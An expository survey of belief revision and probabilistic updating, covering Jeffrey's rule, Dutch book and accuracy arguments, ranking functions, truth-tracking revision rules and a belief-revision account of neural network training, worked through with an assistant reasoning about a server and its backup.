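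A simpler definition of silence would produce an axiom that is too strong. Call an input weakly silent on a probability if it is compatible with every value of that probability. The garbled message is weakly silent on q, since q could have any probability while p has 0.3. An axiom that preserved every probability on which the input is weakly silent would keep q at 0.6. But it would also keep q given p at 4/7 and q given ¬p at 2/3, and with p at 0.3 those values imply that q has probability 0.638. Dietrich and colleagues prove that, with three or more worlds, no rule that covers all Jeffrey inputs can satisfy both this stronger axiom and Responsiveness.

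The same two axioms also fix a rule for some other kinds of input. In *A Unified Characterization of Belief Revision Rules*, a longer version of the paper, Dietrich, List and Bradley (2014) consider an agent that learns a new conditional probability. If the assistant learns that q has a probability of 0.9 given ¬p, the axioms leave p at 0.7 and raise q to 0.67. They call this Adams's rule, after Ernest Adams's work on conditionals.

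Other inputs don't determine a single update. Suppose the assistant learns only that q is at least 90 percent probable. Dietrich and colleagues' framework can represent this input, but the axioms fix only the probabilities conditional on q and on ¬q. Any new probability for q from 0.9 to 1 satisfies both axioms. The update is therefore unique only if the input specifies the changed probabilities exactly.

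An older approach derives the rules by choosing the distribution in I closest to the old one. Several measures of distance lead to Bayes' and Jeffrey's rules, but Adams's rule needs a different measure, so the choice of measure has to be justified. *Generalizing Jeffrey Conditionalization* (2013) raises a related objection, arguing that the point of Jeffrey's rule is to preserve conditional probabilities and that a natural extension of the rule does not always minimise relative entropy, one of the standard distances.

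### Inputs in sequence

When an agent conditions on one statement and then another, the order makes no difference, because either way it ends up with the probabilities given both. With Jeffrey shifts the order can matter, for example when one message shifts the probability of p to 0.3 and another shifts the probability of q to 0.5.

| Order of the shifts | Final probability of p | Final probability of q |
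|---|---|---|
| p, then q | 0.312 | 0.5 |
| q, then p | 0.3 | 0.541 |

The update on the later message produces exactly the probability that message specifies, but it also changes the probability set by the earlier message, because p and q are not independent. *Jeffrey's rule of conditioning generalized to belief functions* (2013) treats this asymmetry as characteristic of the rule. In the extreme case, where an input assigns a probability to every world, the agent adopts the new distribution and ignores the old one.

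The order matters because a Jeffrey input specifies where a probability should end up, not how strongly the message supports that change. If we instead describe each message by its effect on the odds, the order stops mattering. The first message takes the odds of p from 7:3 to 3:7, multiplying them by 9/49. The second takes the odds of q from 3:2 to 1:1, multiplying them by 2/3. An agent that multiplies the probabilities of the p-worlds by 9/49 and those of the q-worlds by 2/3, then rescales the four probabilities to sum to 1, reaches about 0.308 for p and 0.540 for q in either order.

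*From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules* (2026) makes order-independence an axiom. Each input to the update assigns every possibility a loss, a number that is higher the worse the possibility fits the evidence. The axiom, called sequential coherence, requires that updating on two losses one after the other have the same effect as updating on their sum. Without this axiom, the order of the inputs can affect the result. Sequential coherence and the paper's other axioms lead to a rule that multiplies each possibility's old plausibility by exp(−w × loss), where w is a learning rate of zero or more.

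### The Dutch book argument

A separate argument for conditioning shows that an agent with any other plan can lose money whatever happens. Suppose the assistant will soon find out whether the server is up. If it is down, the assistant plans to give q a probability of 0.5 instead of 2/3. A bookmaker who knows this plan offers three deals:

- Before the news, the assistant pays $40 for a ticket worth $60 if the server is down and the backup is current. If the server is up, the bookmaker refunds the $40.
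- Also before the news, the assistant takes a bet that wins it $7 if the server is down and costs it $3 if the server is up.
- If the server is down, the assistant sells the ticket back for $30.

Each deal is fair by the assistant's own probabilities at the time, and the bookmaker could make each one slightly favorable to the assistant by adding a few cents. If the server is down, the assistant loses $10 on the ticket and wins $7 on the bet. If the server is up, it gets its $40 back and loses $3 on the bet. It loses $3 either way. If the assistant planned to give q more than 2/3, the bookmaker would reverse the deals.

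Pettigrew (2019), in *What is conditionalization, and why should we do it?*, gives the general theorem. An agent whose plan assigns one response to each possible piece of evidence is open to a sure loss if and only if the plan departs from conditioning. The theorem assumes that the agent will learn some statement with certainty, that the possible statements form a partition, and that the agent already has an opinion about each of them. It also assumes that the agent has a plan, or at least a fixed disposition. If the assistant had no plan and happened to move q to 0.5 after the news, the bookmaker could not have known in advance which deals would guarantee a profit.

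Pettigrew questions the assumption that a plan must assign exactly one response to each piece of evidence. In his example, a meteorologist is waiting to hear whether a hurricane has hit Florida. She is 60 percent confident that it hit Panama City and 20 percent confident that it hit Pensacola, and she splits the other 20 percent between two towns outside Florida. If she learns that it hit Florida, conditioning raises her confidence in Panama City to 75 percent. Under one alternative plan, she may adopt either 70 or 80 percent, with a similar choice if the hurricane hit elsewhere.

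If the two responses are equally likely, her present probabilities are an average of those she might adopt. A single later deal that is favourable under all the probabilities she might adopt is therefore also favourable under her present ones, so a bookmaker cannot combine it with an earlier deal to guarantee her a loss. The Dutch book argument excludes this plan only if we already assume that a plan must give one answer, which is a serious gap for anyone who uses the argument to establish uniqueness.

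### Expected accuracy

In 2006 Hilary Greaves and David Wallace gave an argument for conditioning that doesn't rely on bets. They score a distribution by how close it is to the truth. Their argument singles out conditioning if the scoring rule is strictly proper, which means that if expected scores are calculated with any distribution's probabilities, that distribution scores better than every other. Under one such rule, the penalty is the squared gap between a statement's probability and its truth value, 1 or 0. By the assistant's starting probabilities, the expected penalty on q if the server is down is 0.222 for conditioning and 0.25 for the plan that sets q to 0.5.

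The proof splits a plan's expected score into parts, one for each possible piece of evidence E. Each part adds up the scores in the worlds where E is true, weighted by those worlds' old probabilities. These weights are proportional to the probabilities given E. Because the scoring rule is strictly proper, the part is highest when the agent adopts exactly those probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof of Theorem 12* carries out this step for a single piece of evidence.

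A similar argument replaces accuracy with the practical benefit of the agent's later decisions. Conditioning is always among the best plans by this measure, but *Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* (2013) notes that other plans are sometimes equally good. For example, if the assistant only has to choose between two actions, several different probabilities for q may lead to the same choice.

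The accuracy argument also assumes that the agent can evaluate plans in advance and knows a partition of possible evidence. Schoenfield (2017), in *Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy*, points out that the agent must also be certain that whatever it learns is true. She proves that if the agent lacks this certainty or doesn't know the partition, the plan with the highest expected accuracy is to condition on the fact that it has learned E, instead of on E itself.

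Suppose the technician always reports a server failure and, when the backup is also out of date, mentions that half the time. The two messages, "the server is down" and "the server is down and the backup is out of date", do not form a partition, because both can be true. If the technician says only that the server is down, conditioning on ¬p gives q a probability of 2/3. But the technician was certain to send this message if q alone was true, and had only an even chance of sending it if neither was true. Conditioning on having received the message gives q a probability of 0.2/(0.2 + 0.05) = 0.8. The probability is higher because the technician didn't mention the backup, and the assistant can use that omission only if it has probabilities for messages as well as for the states of the server and backup.

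Economists derive conditioning from axioms about choice. *Conservative Updating* (2021) describes one such result for agents that maximise expected utility both before and after the news. Dynamic Consistency requires that if an agent would now switch from one action to another in the event of E, it must still prefer the switch after learning E. Consequentialism requires the agent to be indifferent, after learning E, between actions that have the same results wherever E is true. An agent satisfies both axioms exactly when it updates by conditioning. Dynamic Consistency has the same role as the advance plan, because it binds the agent to a preference it had before the news.

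### The prior, the evidence and probability zero

All these arguments take the agent's starting distribution, or prior, as given. A second assistant could give p and q the same probabilities as the first, 0.7 and 0.6, but assign the four worlds 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2. On learning ¬p, it would lower q to 1/3, whereas the first assistant raised it to 2/3. Like Abe and Bob, the two assistants agree on each separate statement but differ on how the statements are connected. Pettigrew notes that subjective Bayesianism permits a wide range of priors but tightly restricts how they change.

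Someone also has to decide how to describe the evidence. Dietrich and colleagues imagine an employer, Ann, who gives a job candidate a probability of 1/2 of being competent. Learning that he has work experience would raise this to 4/5, and she would hire him. She writes to ask whether he has any. His reply is badly written, which she had not considered possible, and she notices this before she reaches his answer. Her probability that he is competent falls to 1/8. She then reads that he has experience. Applying Jeffrey's rule to the bad writing and then Bayes' rule to the experience gives 4/11, and she rejects him.

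We could instead add "writes badly" to Ann's worlds and use only Bayes' rule. She would then need prior probabilities for good and bad letters from every type of candidate, although the possibility had never occurred to her. Dietrich and colleagues consider this unrealistic and recommend using fewer worlds with Jeffrey's rule. Their proposal is simpler, but Jeffrey's rule takes the 1/8 as an input and gives no way of calculating it, so Ann has to make the hardest part of the judgment before she can apply the rule.

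Finally, Bayes' rule does not apply to an input with probability zero, which weakens the contrast with AGM. Suppose an agent believes exactly the statements to which it gives probability 1. An input then has positive probability exactly when it is compatible with the agent's beliefs, and in that case AGM also allows only one new belief set. When the input contradicts the agent's beliefs, AGM leaves a choice and Bayes' rule gives no result. After the assistant has conditioned on ¬p, p has probability zero, and conditioning on a later message that the server is back to normal cannot raise it.

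### Spohn's ranking functions

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn developed ranking functions to keep much of the structure of probability while letting an agent take back what it has accepted. A ranking function κ gives each world a whole number, higher for less plausible worlds, with at least one world at 0. The rank κ(α) of a statement α is the lowest rank of any world where α is true, and the agent believes α if ¬α has a rank above 0.

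The rule for revision resembles Jeffrey's. An input consists of a statement α and a number n, which sets how firmly the agent should believe α afterwards. The agent subtracts κ(α) from the rank of every α-world. For every ¬α-world, it subtracts κ(¬α) and adds n. The differences in rank within each group stay the same, as conditional probabilities do under Jeffrey's rule. If the original ranks are finite, every world keeps a finite rank, so a later input can always make it plausible again.

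The assistant's response to the messages ¬p and ¬q now depends on the firmness n. Suppose "both true", "q alone true", "p alone true" and "neither true" have ranks 0, 1, 2 and 4. If the assistant accepts ¬p with firmness 1, which gives the shift of ranks in Camargo's comparison, it has no view on the server after both messages. With firmness 2, "p alone true" moves to rank 4 and "neither true" to rank 3, so the assistant still believes after ¬q that the server is down.

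Hild and Spohn (2008) argue in *The Measurement of Ranks and the Laws of Iterated Contraction* that an agent's responses to repeated contractions determine its ranks up to a multiplicative constant. This is their answer to the possible objection that the numbers are arbitrary. To give up α, the agent lowers the ranks of all the ¬α-worlds by the same amount, until the lowest of those ranks is 0.

When an assistant with the ranks above gives up p, "q alone true" drops to 0 and "neither true" drops to 3. If it then gives up q, it readmits only "p alone true", which has rank 2. A second assistant that starts with "neither true" at 3 orders the worlds in the same way, but giving up p lowers "neither true" to 2, so giving up q readmits both "p alone true" and "neither true". An assistant's behaviour therefore shows whether the gap between "q alone true" and "neither true" is larger than the gap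 between "both true" and "p alone true". Hild and Spohn's result extends such comparisons to the complete ranking function.

The result lets us measure ranks once we choose a unit, as with lengths, but it doesn't determine which ranks an agent should start with. The unit also matters for revision, because the firmness n uses the same scale. If we double all four ranks, the assistant's contractions stay the same. But if it still accepts ¬p with firmness 1 and then learns ¬q, it returns to believing p, whereas with the original ranks it would have no view on p. A designer who adopts Spohn's rule therefore has to supply a firmness for every input.

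Ranking functions satisfy the AGM axioms when any rank above 0 for ¬α is enough for believing α. Raidl and Rott, in *Threshold-based belief change*, require a higher rank, and find that most of the AGM postulates still hold but Vacuity, which they call Preservation, fails. Suppose an assistant believes α only if ¬α has a rank of at least 2. It ranks "both true" at 0, "only p true" and "only q true" at 1, and "neither true" at 2, so it believes only "p or q" and its consequences. If it learns ¬p, "only q true" moves to 0 and "neither true" to 1, which is too low for it to believe q. Vacuity requires that belief because ¬p is compatible with "p or q".

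### Lin and Kelly on belief and probability

The same conflict arises when an agent assigns probabilities to statements and accepts some that are less than certain. The obvious method is to accept every statement whose probability reaches a threshold, along with everything that follows from those statements. In a fair lottery with three tickets and a threshold of 2/3, the agent accepts, for each ticket, that it will lose, but also accepts that one of them will win. Lin and Kelly (2012), in *Propositional Reasoning that Tracks Probabilistic Reasoning*, describe another problem that remains even when the threshold is high enough to avoid this contradiction.

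Let ticket 1 have a 1/2 chance of winning and tickets 2 and 3 a 1/4 chance each, with an acceptance threshold of 3/4. The agent accepts that tickets 2 and 3 will lose, and therefore that ticket 1 will win. It then learns that ticket 3 is out of the lottery. The chance that ticket 1 wins rises to 2/3, and the chance that ticket 2 loses falls to 2/3. Both are below the threshold, so the agent stops accepting that ticket 1 will win, even though the evidence made that more likely.

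Lin and Kelly want an agent to be able to revise its beliefs directly, without going back to its probabilities, and still reach the beliefs that conditioning would have produced. They say that a method of forming beliefs tracks conditioning if forming beliefs from the probabilities and then revising those beliefs by E always gives the same result as conditioning the probabilities on E and then forming beliefs.

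Their theorem concerns questions with at least three possible answers. No sensible method that tracks conditioning can satisfy both Inclusion and Vacuity, so none can satisfy all of AGM. A sensible method meets four conditions:

- It never leads to contradictory beliefs.
- For each answer, it accepts that answer throughout some region of the space of distributions, however small.
- Throughout some such region, it leaves more than one answer open.
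- If it accepts an answer, it still accepts it when the probabilities move straight towards certainty in that answer.

A simple case shows the conflict. Suppose that when only two answers remain, the agent accepts one if it is more than three times as probable as the other. Let the answers A, B and C have probabilities in the ratio 6 : 5 : 1.9.

1. If the agent learned that B is false, it would accept A, since 6/1.9 is above 3. By Inclusion, its present beliefs together with "not B" must imply A, so it has already ruled out C.
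2. If it learned that A is false, it would not accept B, since 5/1.9 is below 3. But if B were still open, Vacuity would require it to accept B, because C is already ruled out. So the agent has ruled out B as well, and it believes A.
3. If it now learns that C is false, Vacuity requires it to keep believing A. But A and B are in the ratio 6 : 5, which is far below the ratio it needs to accept A.

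Lin and Kelly's proof generalizes this kind of argument. A method that satisfies both axioms and tracks conditioning has to choose between any two answers at every ratio of their probabilities except possibly one, so it almost never accepts a disjunction of two answers without accepting one of them.

They recommend giving up Vacuity, and describe a case where it seems wrong anyway. At most one of two friends, Nogot and Havit, owns a Ford. Nogot shows us a set of car keys, so we think he probably owns a Ford, and we believe that one of the two friends does. We then learn that Nogot was only pretending. This is compatible with our belief that one of them owns a Ford, but it removes our main reason for believing it, and it would be odd to conclude that Havit must own one.

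Under their alternative, the agent rejects an answer if some other answer is more than t times as probable, where t is greater than 1. These comparisons rank the answers, though they may leave some pairs uncompared, and the agent can revise using only this ranking. Conditioning never changes the odds between answers that remain possible, so the ranking gives the same result before and after conditioning. The method satisfies Inclusion and avoids both lottery problems.

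With t = 3, the assistant also violates Vacuity on its original probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. "Both true" is four times as probable as "neither true", so the assistant believes "p or q". When it learns ¬p, only "q alone true" and "neither true" remain, at odds of 2 to 1, and it holds no view on q. AGM would require it to conclude that the backup is current, although the probability of that is only 2/3.

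*Belief Revision from Probability* (2023) develops a rival account of how beliefs depend on probabilities, and its principles are also much weaker than AGM's. For an agent that accepts uncertain statements, these results support Bonanno's objection to Vacuity without relying on intuitions about the shellfish example.

Lin and Kelly also prove a representation theorem: a method that uses rankings of this kind tracks conditioning and meets the last of the four conditions above exactly when it ranks answers by odds. The theorem does not fix the thresholds, which can differ from one pair of answers to another. The beliefs also depend on which question the agent is trying to answer. With t = 2, if the question is only whether the server is up, the assistant believes that it is, since the odds are 7 to 3. If the question is which of the four worlds is actual, the assistant does not believe that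 the server is up, because "q alone true" is half as probable as "both true" and so remains open.

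## Choosing among revision rules by whether they reach the truth

An agent can satisfy every axiom described so far and still never arrive at true beliefs. The philosopher Kevin Kelly, who studied this problem in the 1990s, writes in his Carnegie Mellon University profile, *Kevin Kelly*, that he was astonished nobody had asked whether the proposed revision rules were any good at finding the truth. His test of the rules comes from formal learning theory, which studies how an agent should use observations to reach correct and informative conclusions.

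The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) gives a simple example. A bold observer believes that all ravens are black until a raven of another colour turns up. A sceptic never generalises, however many black ravens appear. If all ravens are black, the bold observer is right, but the sceptic never answers the question of whether they are. Learning theorists object that the sceptic's method fails in a case it is supposed to cover, though they grant that the next raven could be white.

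### Identification in the limit

A learning problem consists of a set of possible worlds and a set of observations, each of which is true in some of those worlds. Both sets can be infinite, but their members can be listed one by one, and no two worlds make exactly the same observations true. The agent receives an endless stream of observations. The stream is sound if every observation in it is true, and complete if every true observation appears at least once.

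A method identifies a world in the limit if, on every sound and complete stream for that world, the agent eventually comes to believe that exactly this world is the actual one and never stops believing it. The method solves a problem if it identifies every world in the problem. A revision rule is universal if, with a suitable starting ordering for each problem, it solves every problem that some method can solve.

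Suppose the assistant reads a fault log, given that the server is down, the backup is out of date, or both. The log records only faults, never that something is working. If only the server is down, the log repeats "the server is down" forever. The assistant can identify the faults in the limit by assuming there is only one until the log records the other. It never becomes certain that the log won't record a second fault, but identification in the limit doesn't require certainty.

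### Inductive amnesia

In 1999 Kelly showed that strict forms of minimal change can produce "inductive amnesia", in which an agent can predict the future only if it cannot remember the past. Aravanis connects this result to later work on learning.

A small case shows how this happens under natural revision, which moves only the most plausible worlds satisfying the input to the top. An assistant is told whether Monday's backup worked, then whether Tuesday's did. There are four worlds: both backups worked, only Monday's did, only Tuesday's did, or neither did. In the optimistic ordering, the two worlds where Tuesday's backup worked tie for first and the other two tie for last. In the flat ordering, all four tie. The assistant learns that Monday's backup worked, and then that Tuesday's failed.

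| Starting order | Rule | View of Tuesday after the first report | View of Monday after the second report |
|---|---|---|---|
| flat | natural | none | it worked |
| optimistic | natural | it will work | none |
| optimistic | restrained | it will work | it worked |
| optimistic | lexicographic | it will work | it worked |

With the optimistic ordering, natural revision loses Monday's result the same way it lost the payroll message, because the two worlds where Tuesday's backup fails stay tied.

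A different starting order would help with this pair of reports, but no order works for all four possible pairs. Suppose the assistant expects the same result on Tuesday, say success, whichever report it receives on Monday. Then Monday's report never changes the order of the two worlds where Tuesday's backup fails. That order can put at most one of Monday's results first, so after a failure on Tuesday the assistant will sometimes forget Monday's report.

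Now suppose the assistant's expectation for Tuesday depends on Monday's result. In one such case, it expects Tuesday's backup to go the same way as Monday's, and it initially ranks "both worked" at least as high as "neither worked". When it hears that Monday's backup failed, it expects Tuesday's to fail too, so it must have initially ranked "neither worked" above "only Tuesday's worked". It then hears that Tuesday's backup worked. The best remaining candidate is "both worked", so the assistant now believes that Monday's backup worked, even though the log recorded a failure. The other cases are similar.

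Lexicographic revision avoids the problem because it always combines compatible messages.

### Which rules are universal

Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets (2019), in *Truth-Tracking by Belief Revision*, compared natural and lexicographic revision with conditioning, which deletes every world where the input is false and keeps the order of the rest. They proved that on sound and complete streams, conditioning and lexicographic revision are universal, but natural revision is not.

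The proof for conditioning relies on tell-tales. A tell-tale for a world s is a finite set of observations that are all true in s. Any other world that fits the set must also make true at least one observation that is false in s. In the fault log, "the server is down" is a tell-tale for the world where only the server is at fault. The world with both faults also fits, but in that world the log would eventually report the backup fault.

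In a solvable problem, every world has a tell-tale. If a method identifies a world s, some finite run of observations true in s must lead it to answer s and keep that answer whatever further observations true in s it receives. Otherwise there would be a stream of observations for s on which the method kept changing its answer. The observations in that run form a tell-tale for s, because if another world t fitted them and made true only observations also true in s, the method would keep answering s even when t was the actual world.

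The tell-tales then supply the starting ordering, in which each world ranks above every other world that fits its tell-tale. (The printed definition reverses this ranking, but the proof requires the direction given here.) Baltag and colleagues enlarge some of the tell-tales to prevent cycles in the ordering, then extend it to rank all the worlds. Once the agent has received the whole tell-tale for the actual world s, conditioning has deleted every world that does not fit it. The other remaining worlds all rank below s, and true observations never delete s.

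Lexicographic revision works for the same reason. If every input is true, the worlds that satisfy all of them stay ranked above the others in their original order, and these are the worlds that conditioning would have kept.

The fault log has the structure of Baltag and colleagues' counterexample to natural revision. If only the server is down, the assistant hears only "the server is down", which is also true if both faults are present. Natural revision never changes the order of two worlds that both satisfy the input, so the assistant can reach the truth in this case only if "server only" starts above "both". By the same argument, "backup only" has to start above "both". If both faults are present, each report about the server moves "server only" to the top, and each report about the backup moves "backup only" to the top. "Both" always stays last, even though it is the only world that fits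 everything the assistant has heard.

Restrained revision also fails here, because it changes the order of the remaining worlds only by breaking ties, and "both" has to start strictly below the other two. Lexicographic revision is therefore the only universal rule among the three elementary ones.

Kelly (1998), in *The Learning Power of Belief Revision*, found that learning power depends sharply on the details of the methods that Spohn, Boutilier, Darwiche and Pearl had proposed. The fault log shows this for Spohn's ranking functions. Suppose "server only" and "backup only" start at rank 0 and "both" starts at rank 1, and the log reports the server once and then the backup repeatedly. If the assistant accepts each report with firmness 1, "backup only" and "both" end up tied at rank 0, and further reports about the backup don't separate them. Changing the starting ranks would not solve the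 problem at that firmness. With firmness 2, "both" reaches rank 0 and "backup only" stays at rank 1, so the assistant finds the truth.

### Orderings with no most plausible world

The universality theorem allows some unusual starting orderings. Suppose an unknown number of customers have lost data, and the assistant receives only upper bounds, such as "at most 40 customers". Every true bound eventually arrives. The assistant can solve this problem by always believing that the lowest bound so far is the exact number.

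To get this behaviour from conditioning, the assistant must always rank larger numbers as more plausible than smaller ones, so that no world is the most plausible. If it ranked the world with 10 customers first and the true number were 25, every bound it received would also be true of 10, so it would never have a reason to stop believing the number is 10. Baltag and colleagues conclude that no AGM-like rule is universal if its starting ordering must always have a most plausible world.

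This conflicts with the usual picture of a belief set, because before the first message the assistant believes of every number that the true figure is higher, and no world makes all of those beliefs true. The problem goes away if the assistant can also receive negations, such as "more than 20 customers". Conditioning and lexicographic revision then reach the truth from any ordering that ranks the worlds first, second, third and so on, because only finitely many worlds rank above the actual one and observations in the stream eventually rule out each of them.

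### Streams that contain errors

Real messages are sometimes false. Baltag and colleagues call a stream fair if it is complete and contains only finitely many errors, all of which later messages correct by stating the opposite. Conditioning fails on such streams because one false message deletes the actual world and no correction can bring it back.

Lexicographic revision remains universal on fair streams, provided that the negation of every observation is also an observation. Suppose the assistant receives a false message that the server is down, then some other messages, and then a correction that the server is up. The false message changed the order only between worlds that disagree about the server. The correction puts every world where the server is up above every world where it is down, so the final ordering is the same as it would have been without the false message.

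Natural revision can lead to false beliefs even after every error has been corrected. *Who is Afraid of Minimal Revision?* (Baccini, Christoff and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with the same four worlds as the server case. Suppose the server is up, the backup is out of date, and the assistant starts by treating all four worlds as equally plausible.

| Message | True? | What the assistant then believes |
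|---|---|---|
| The backup is current | no | the backup is current |
| The server is down | no | the server is down, the backup is current |
| The server is up | yes | the server is up, the backup is current |
| The backup is out of date (repeated for ever) | yes | the backup is out of date, no view on the server |

At the last step, the two worlds where the backup is out of date are still tied, because the first false message put both at the bottom and nothing since has separated them. The assistant has lost a correct belief about the server that the last message did not contradict. An agent can make similar mistakes on its own if it systematically misreads some observations. *Cognitive Bias and Belief Revision* (2023) studies this kind of bias.

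However, the definition of a fair stream favours lexicographic revision, because it guarantees that the last message about any disputed observation is true, and lexicographic revision always accepts the last message. Without that guarantee, if the last report about the server is false, the assistant ends up wrong about the server.

### Where natural revision succeeds

Baccini and colleagues also prove that natural revision solves every problem in a large class, called finitely identifiable problems, when all the observations are true. In these problems, each world has a finite set of observations that are jointly true only in that world. The agent starts with all worlds tied at the top. The actual world stays there because it satisfies every input, while each observation removes the worlds where it is false, until only the actual world is left at the top.

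The fault log is not finitely identifiable, because every report that fits "server only" also fits "both". But a problem with finitely many worlds is finitely identifiable whenever the negation of every observation is also an observation. Baltag and colleagues claimed that natural revision is not universal on problems with negations. They illustrated this with a four-world example, but its list of observations omits the required negations. Baccini and colleagues cite earlier work for this kind of failure of natural revision, and their theorem implies that it can occur only with infinitely many worlds.

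Success can still depend on the agent's initial ordering. For the server problem, where each report gives the truth value of p or of q, Baccini and colleagues find that natural revision succeeds only from the flat ordering, one of the 75 ways to rank the four worlds. Lexicographic revision and conditioning succeed from all 75, because only one world fits once the assistant has heard the truth about both p and q.

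The flat ordering represents an assistant with no opinions about the server or the backup. The assistant in the running example starts out believing p and q, so natural revision fails from all thirteen orderings that assistant could have. With the strict order used earlier, the message ¬q made the assistant go back to believing p. Suppose neither statement is true and the assistant keeps receiving the true messages ¬p and ¬q in alternation. The first two messages together are enough to establish that both the server and the backup have a problem, but the assistant switches forever between believing that only the server does and believing that only the backup does.

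### How far the test narrows the choice

The test gives a reason to reject natural and restrained revision, which the AGM and Darwiche–Pearl axioms permit. This reason applies only if the agent must solve problems like the fault log or starts with opinions that may be wrong. Natural revision is safe for an assistant that starts with no opinions and receives only true reports, positive and negative, about finitely many facts.

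Several methods pass this test. Conditioning and lexicographic revision lead to the same beliefs on every sound stream, so they can differ only when the stream contains errors. The test also sets no limit on how long an agent may take to reach the truth. An assistant could hold arbitrary beliefs while it stored its first thousand messages, then process them all by lexicographic revision. It would still identify the truth in the limit, but it would be too unreliable to use while it was storing messages.

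Other tests can favour other rules. *Iterated belief revision: from postulates to abilities* (2025) examines which states of belief an agent can reach by some sequence of inputs. Lexicographic revision never makes two worlds equally plausible if one started out more plausible than the other. An agent using it may therefore be unable to reach a state where it accepts one world as actual and regards all the others as equally implausible. Full-meet revision, which performed badly in the server case, can produce that state, though it cannot produce some others.

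Even a designer who settles on lexicographic revision has to choose a suitable starting ordering. In the fault log, only three of the thirteen orderings of the three worlds lead to the truth in every case, the ones that rank each single-fault world above "both". An assistant that started by assuming both faults were present would never stop believing in two faults if there was only one. To know that the assistant should start with the more optimistic assumption, the designer has to know that the log reports only faults, never that something is working.

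## Neural network training described as belief revision

Aravanis argues that operations from belief revision theory can describe how training changes a neural network, at least one with binary inputs and outputs, even though nobody designs training in terms of worlds and belief sets.

### From a network's answers to a belief set

A feed-forward network passes numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant called a bias, and applies a fixed function to the total. In Aravanis's binary networks, every input to the network is 0 or 1, and the final output counts as "yes" if it reaches a threshold such as 0.5. Each complete set of input values, here called a pattern, corresponds to one possible world. The network's belief set is the one whose possible worlds are exactly the patterns that produce a "yes". A network with several outputs has one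 belief set for each output.

The simplest useful example is a single unit that receives p (the server is up) and q (the backup is current) and is trained to output 1 if both are true and 0 otherwise. Its output is σ(w₁p + w₂q + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and both weights and the bias start at zero. After each example, training adds the label minus the output to b and to the weight of each true statement. This is a standard gradient step with a learning rate of 1. One pass through the four examples gives these outputs.

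| After training on | neither | q alone | p alone | both | Belief set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing yet | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | only logical truths |
| neither, label 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 | contradictory |
| q alone, label 0 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.22 | contradictory |
| p alone, label 0 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.14 | contradictory |
| both, label 1 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.68 | p or q |

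A network that outputs "yes" for every input corresponds to an agent with no opinions, and one that outputs "no" for every input corresponds to an agent that believes a contradiction.

### How revision and contraction reproduce a training run

Aravanis measures the distance between two belief sets by the set of worlds that belong to one and not the other. Between Cn({p}) and Cn({q}), this set contains "p alone true" and "q alone true". Each training step then becomes a revision followed by a contraction:

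Kᵢ₊₁ = (Kᵢ ∗ φ₁) ÷ φ₂.

The revision by φ₁ removes the patterns for which the network no longer outputs yes, and the contraction by φ₂ adds those for which it now does. If the old and new belief sets share some worlds, φ₁ is true in exactly those worlds, and φ₂ is false in exactly the worlds to be added. If they share none, φ₁ is true in exactly the new belief set's worlds, and φ₂ is a tautology, so the contraction does nothing.

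In an earlier paper, Aravanis proved that full-meet revision and contraction can reproduce any training step this way. Because full-meet revision violates the Darwiche–Pearl axioms, the later paper uses lexicographic revision instead. It pairs this with moderate contraction, a rule from Ramachandran, Nayak and Orgun. Like other AGM contractions, moderate contraction gives up α by readmitting the most plausible ¬α-worlds. It ranks the other ¬α-worlds next and the remaining α-worlds last, keeping the old order within each group. Like lexicographic revision, it determines exactly one new ordering.

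One of the paper's examples has five worlds, r₁ to r₅. The network first outputs yes only for r₁, then only for r₄ and r₅, and finally for every world except r₁. The starting ordering ranks r₁ first and ties the other four. Revising by a sentence true only in r₄ and r₅ ranks those two first, r₁ next, and r₂ and r₃ last. Contracting by a sentence false only in r₂ and r₃ then adds both worlds to the accepted set of r₄ and r₅, because r₂ and r₃ are still tied.

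This second step depends on the tie. If r₂ had been in an earlier belief set and r₃ had not, r₂ would rank higher and the contraction would readmit it alone. Aravanis therefore assumes that the distance from each belief set to any later one contains the distance from every belief set in between to that later one. For yes-or-no outputs, this means the answer to each pattern changes at most once during training. So a world that enters the belief set has never been in it before, and no earlier step has separated it from the others entering with it.

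Aravanis grants that a network's design does not guarantee this condition, but says that it tends to hold in practice, citing two small networks. One learned to recognise when at least two of three inputs are 1. It initially classified all eight possible patterns as positive, then corrected the four wrong answers in three stages as its accuracy rose from 50 to 100 percent. The other learned to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones using 30 black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels. Its accuracy on those images rose from 43 to 97 percent over five stages. Aravanis reports that its belief sets also met the condition, but a belief set for 100 pixels covers more than 10³⁰ patterns, and 30 images cannot show how the network's answers to the rest changed.

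The single unit in the table violates the condition because its output for "both" goes from yes to no and back to yes. Taking smaller steps on all four examples at once does not prevent this reversal. Three of the four labels are 0, so the bias falls first and the unit outputs no for every input before it learns to output yes for "both".

### Choosing the sentences afterwards

The main weakness of the description is that φ₁ and φ₂ come from comparing the belief sets before and after the step. Aravanis interprets them as logical counterparts of the training signal. In the table, however, the first example specifies only that "neither" should get a no. The construction makes φ₁ a contradiction, because revising by a contradiction is what takes an agent with no opinions to a contradictory belief set. The sentences for the next two examples are also contradictions, and the sentence for the fourth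 is "p or q". With these sentences, lexicographic revision reproduces the whole run, even though the run violates Aravanis's condition.

With only two statements, p and q, describing training as a series of AGM revisions and contractions excludes no change from one consistent belief set to another. There are fifteen such sets, and therefore 210 possible moves between them. One full-meet revision followed by one full-meet contraction can produce any of these moves. Any other AGM rules can also produce them, though they may need more steps. The agent first revises by a sentence true in only one of the worlds that the target beliefs allow, so that it considers only that world possible. It then adds the other target worlds one at a time, contracting each time by a sentence false only in the world to be added. For example, an agent that believes p and q can revise by "p and not q" and then give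 up "if q then p", after which it believes that exactly one of the two is true. Each move takes at most four inputs, whatever the plausibility ordering.

Describing training as belief revision requires contraction, which adds worlds to those the agent considers possible. *Iterated belief revision: from postulates to abilities* proves that revision alone can never return an agent to having no opinions, provided the agent accepts each input and tautologies change nothing. A network can easily return to outputting yes for everything, which corresponds to having no opinions.

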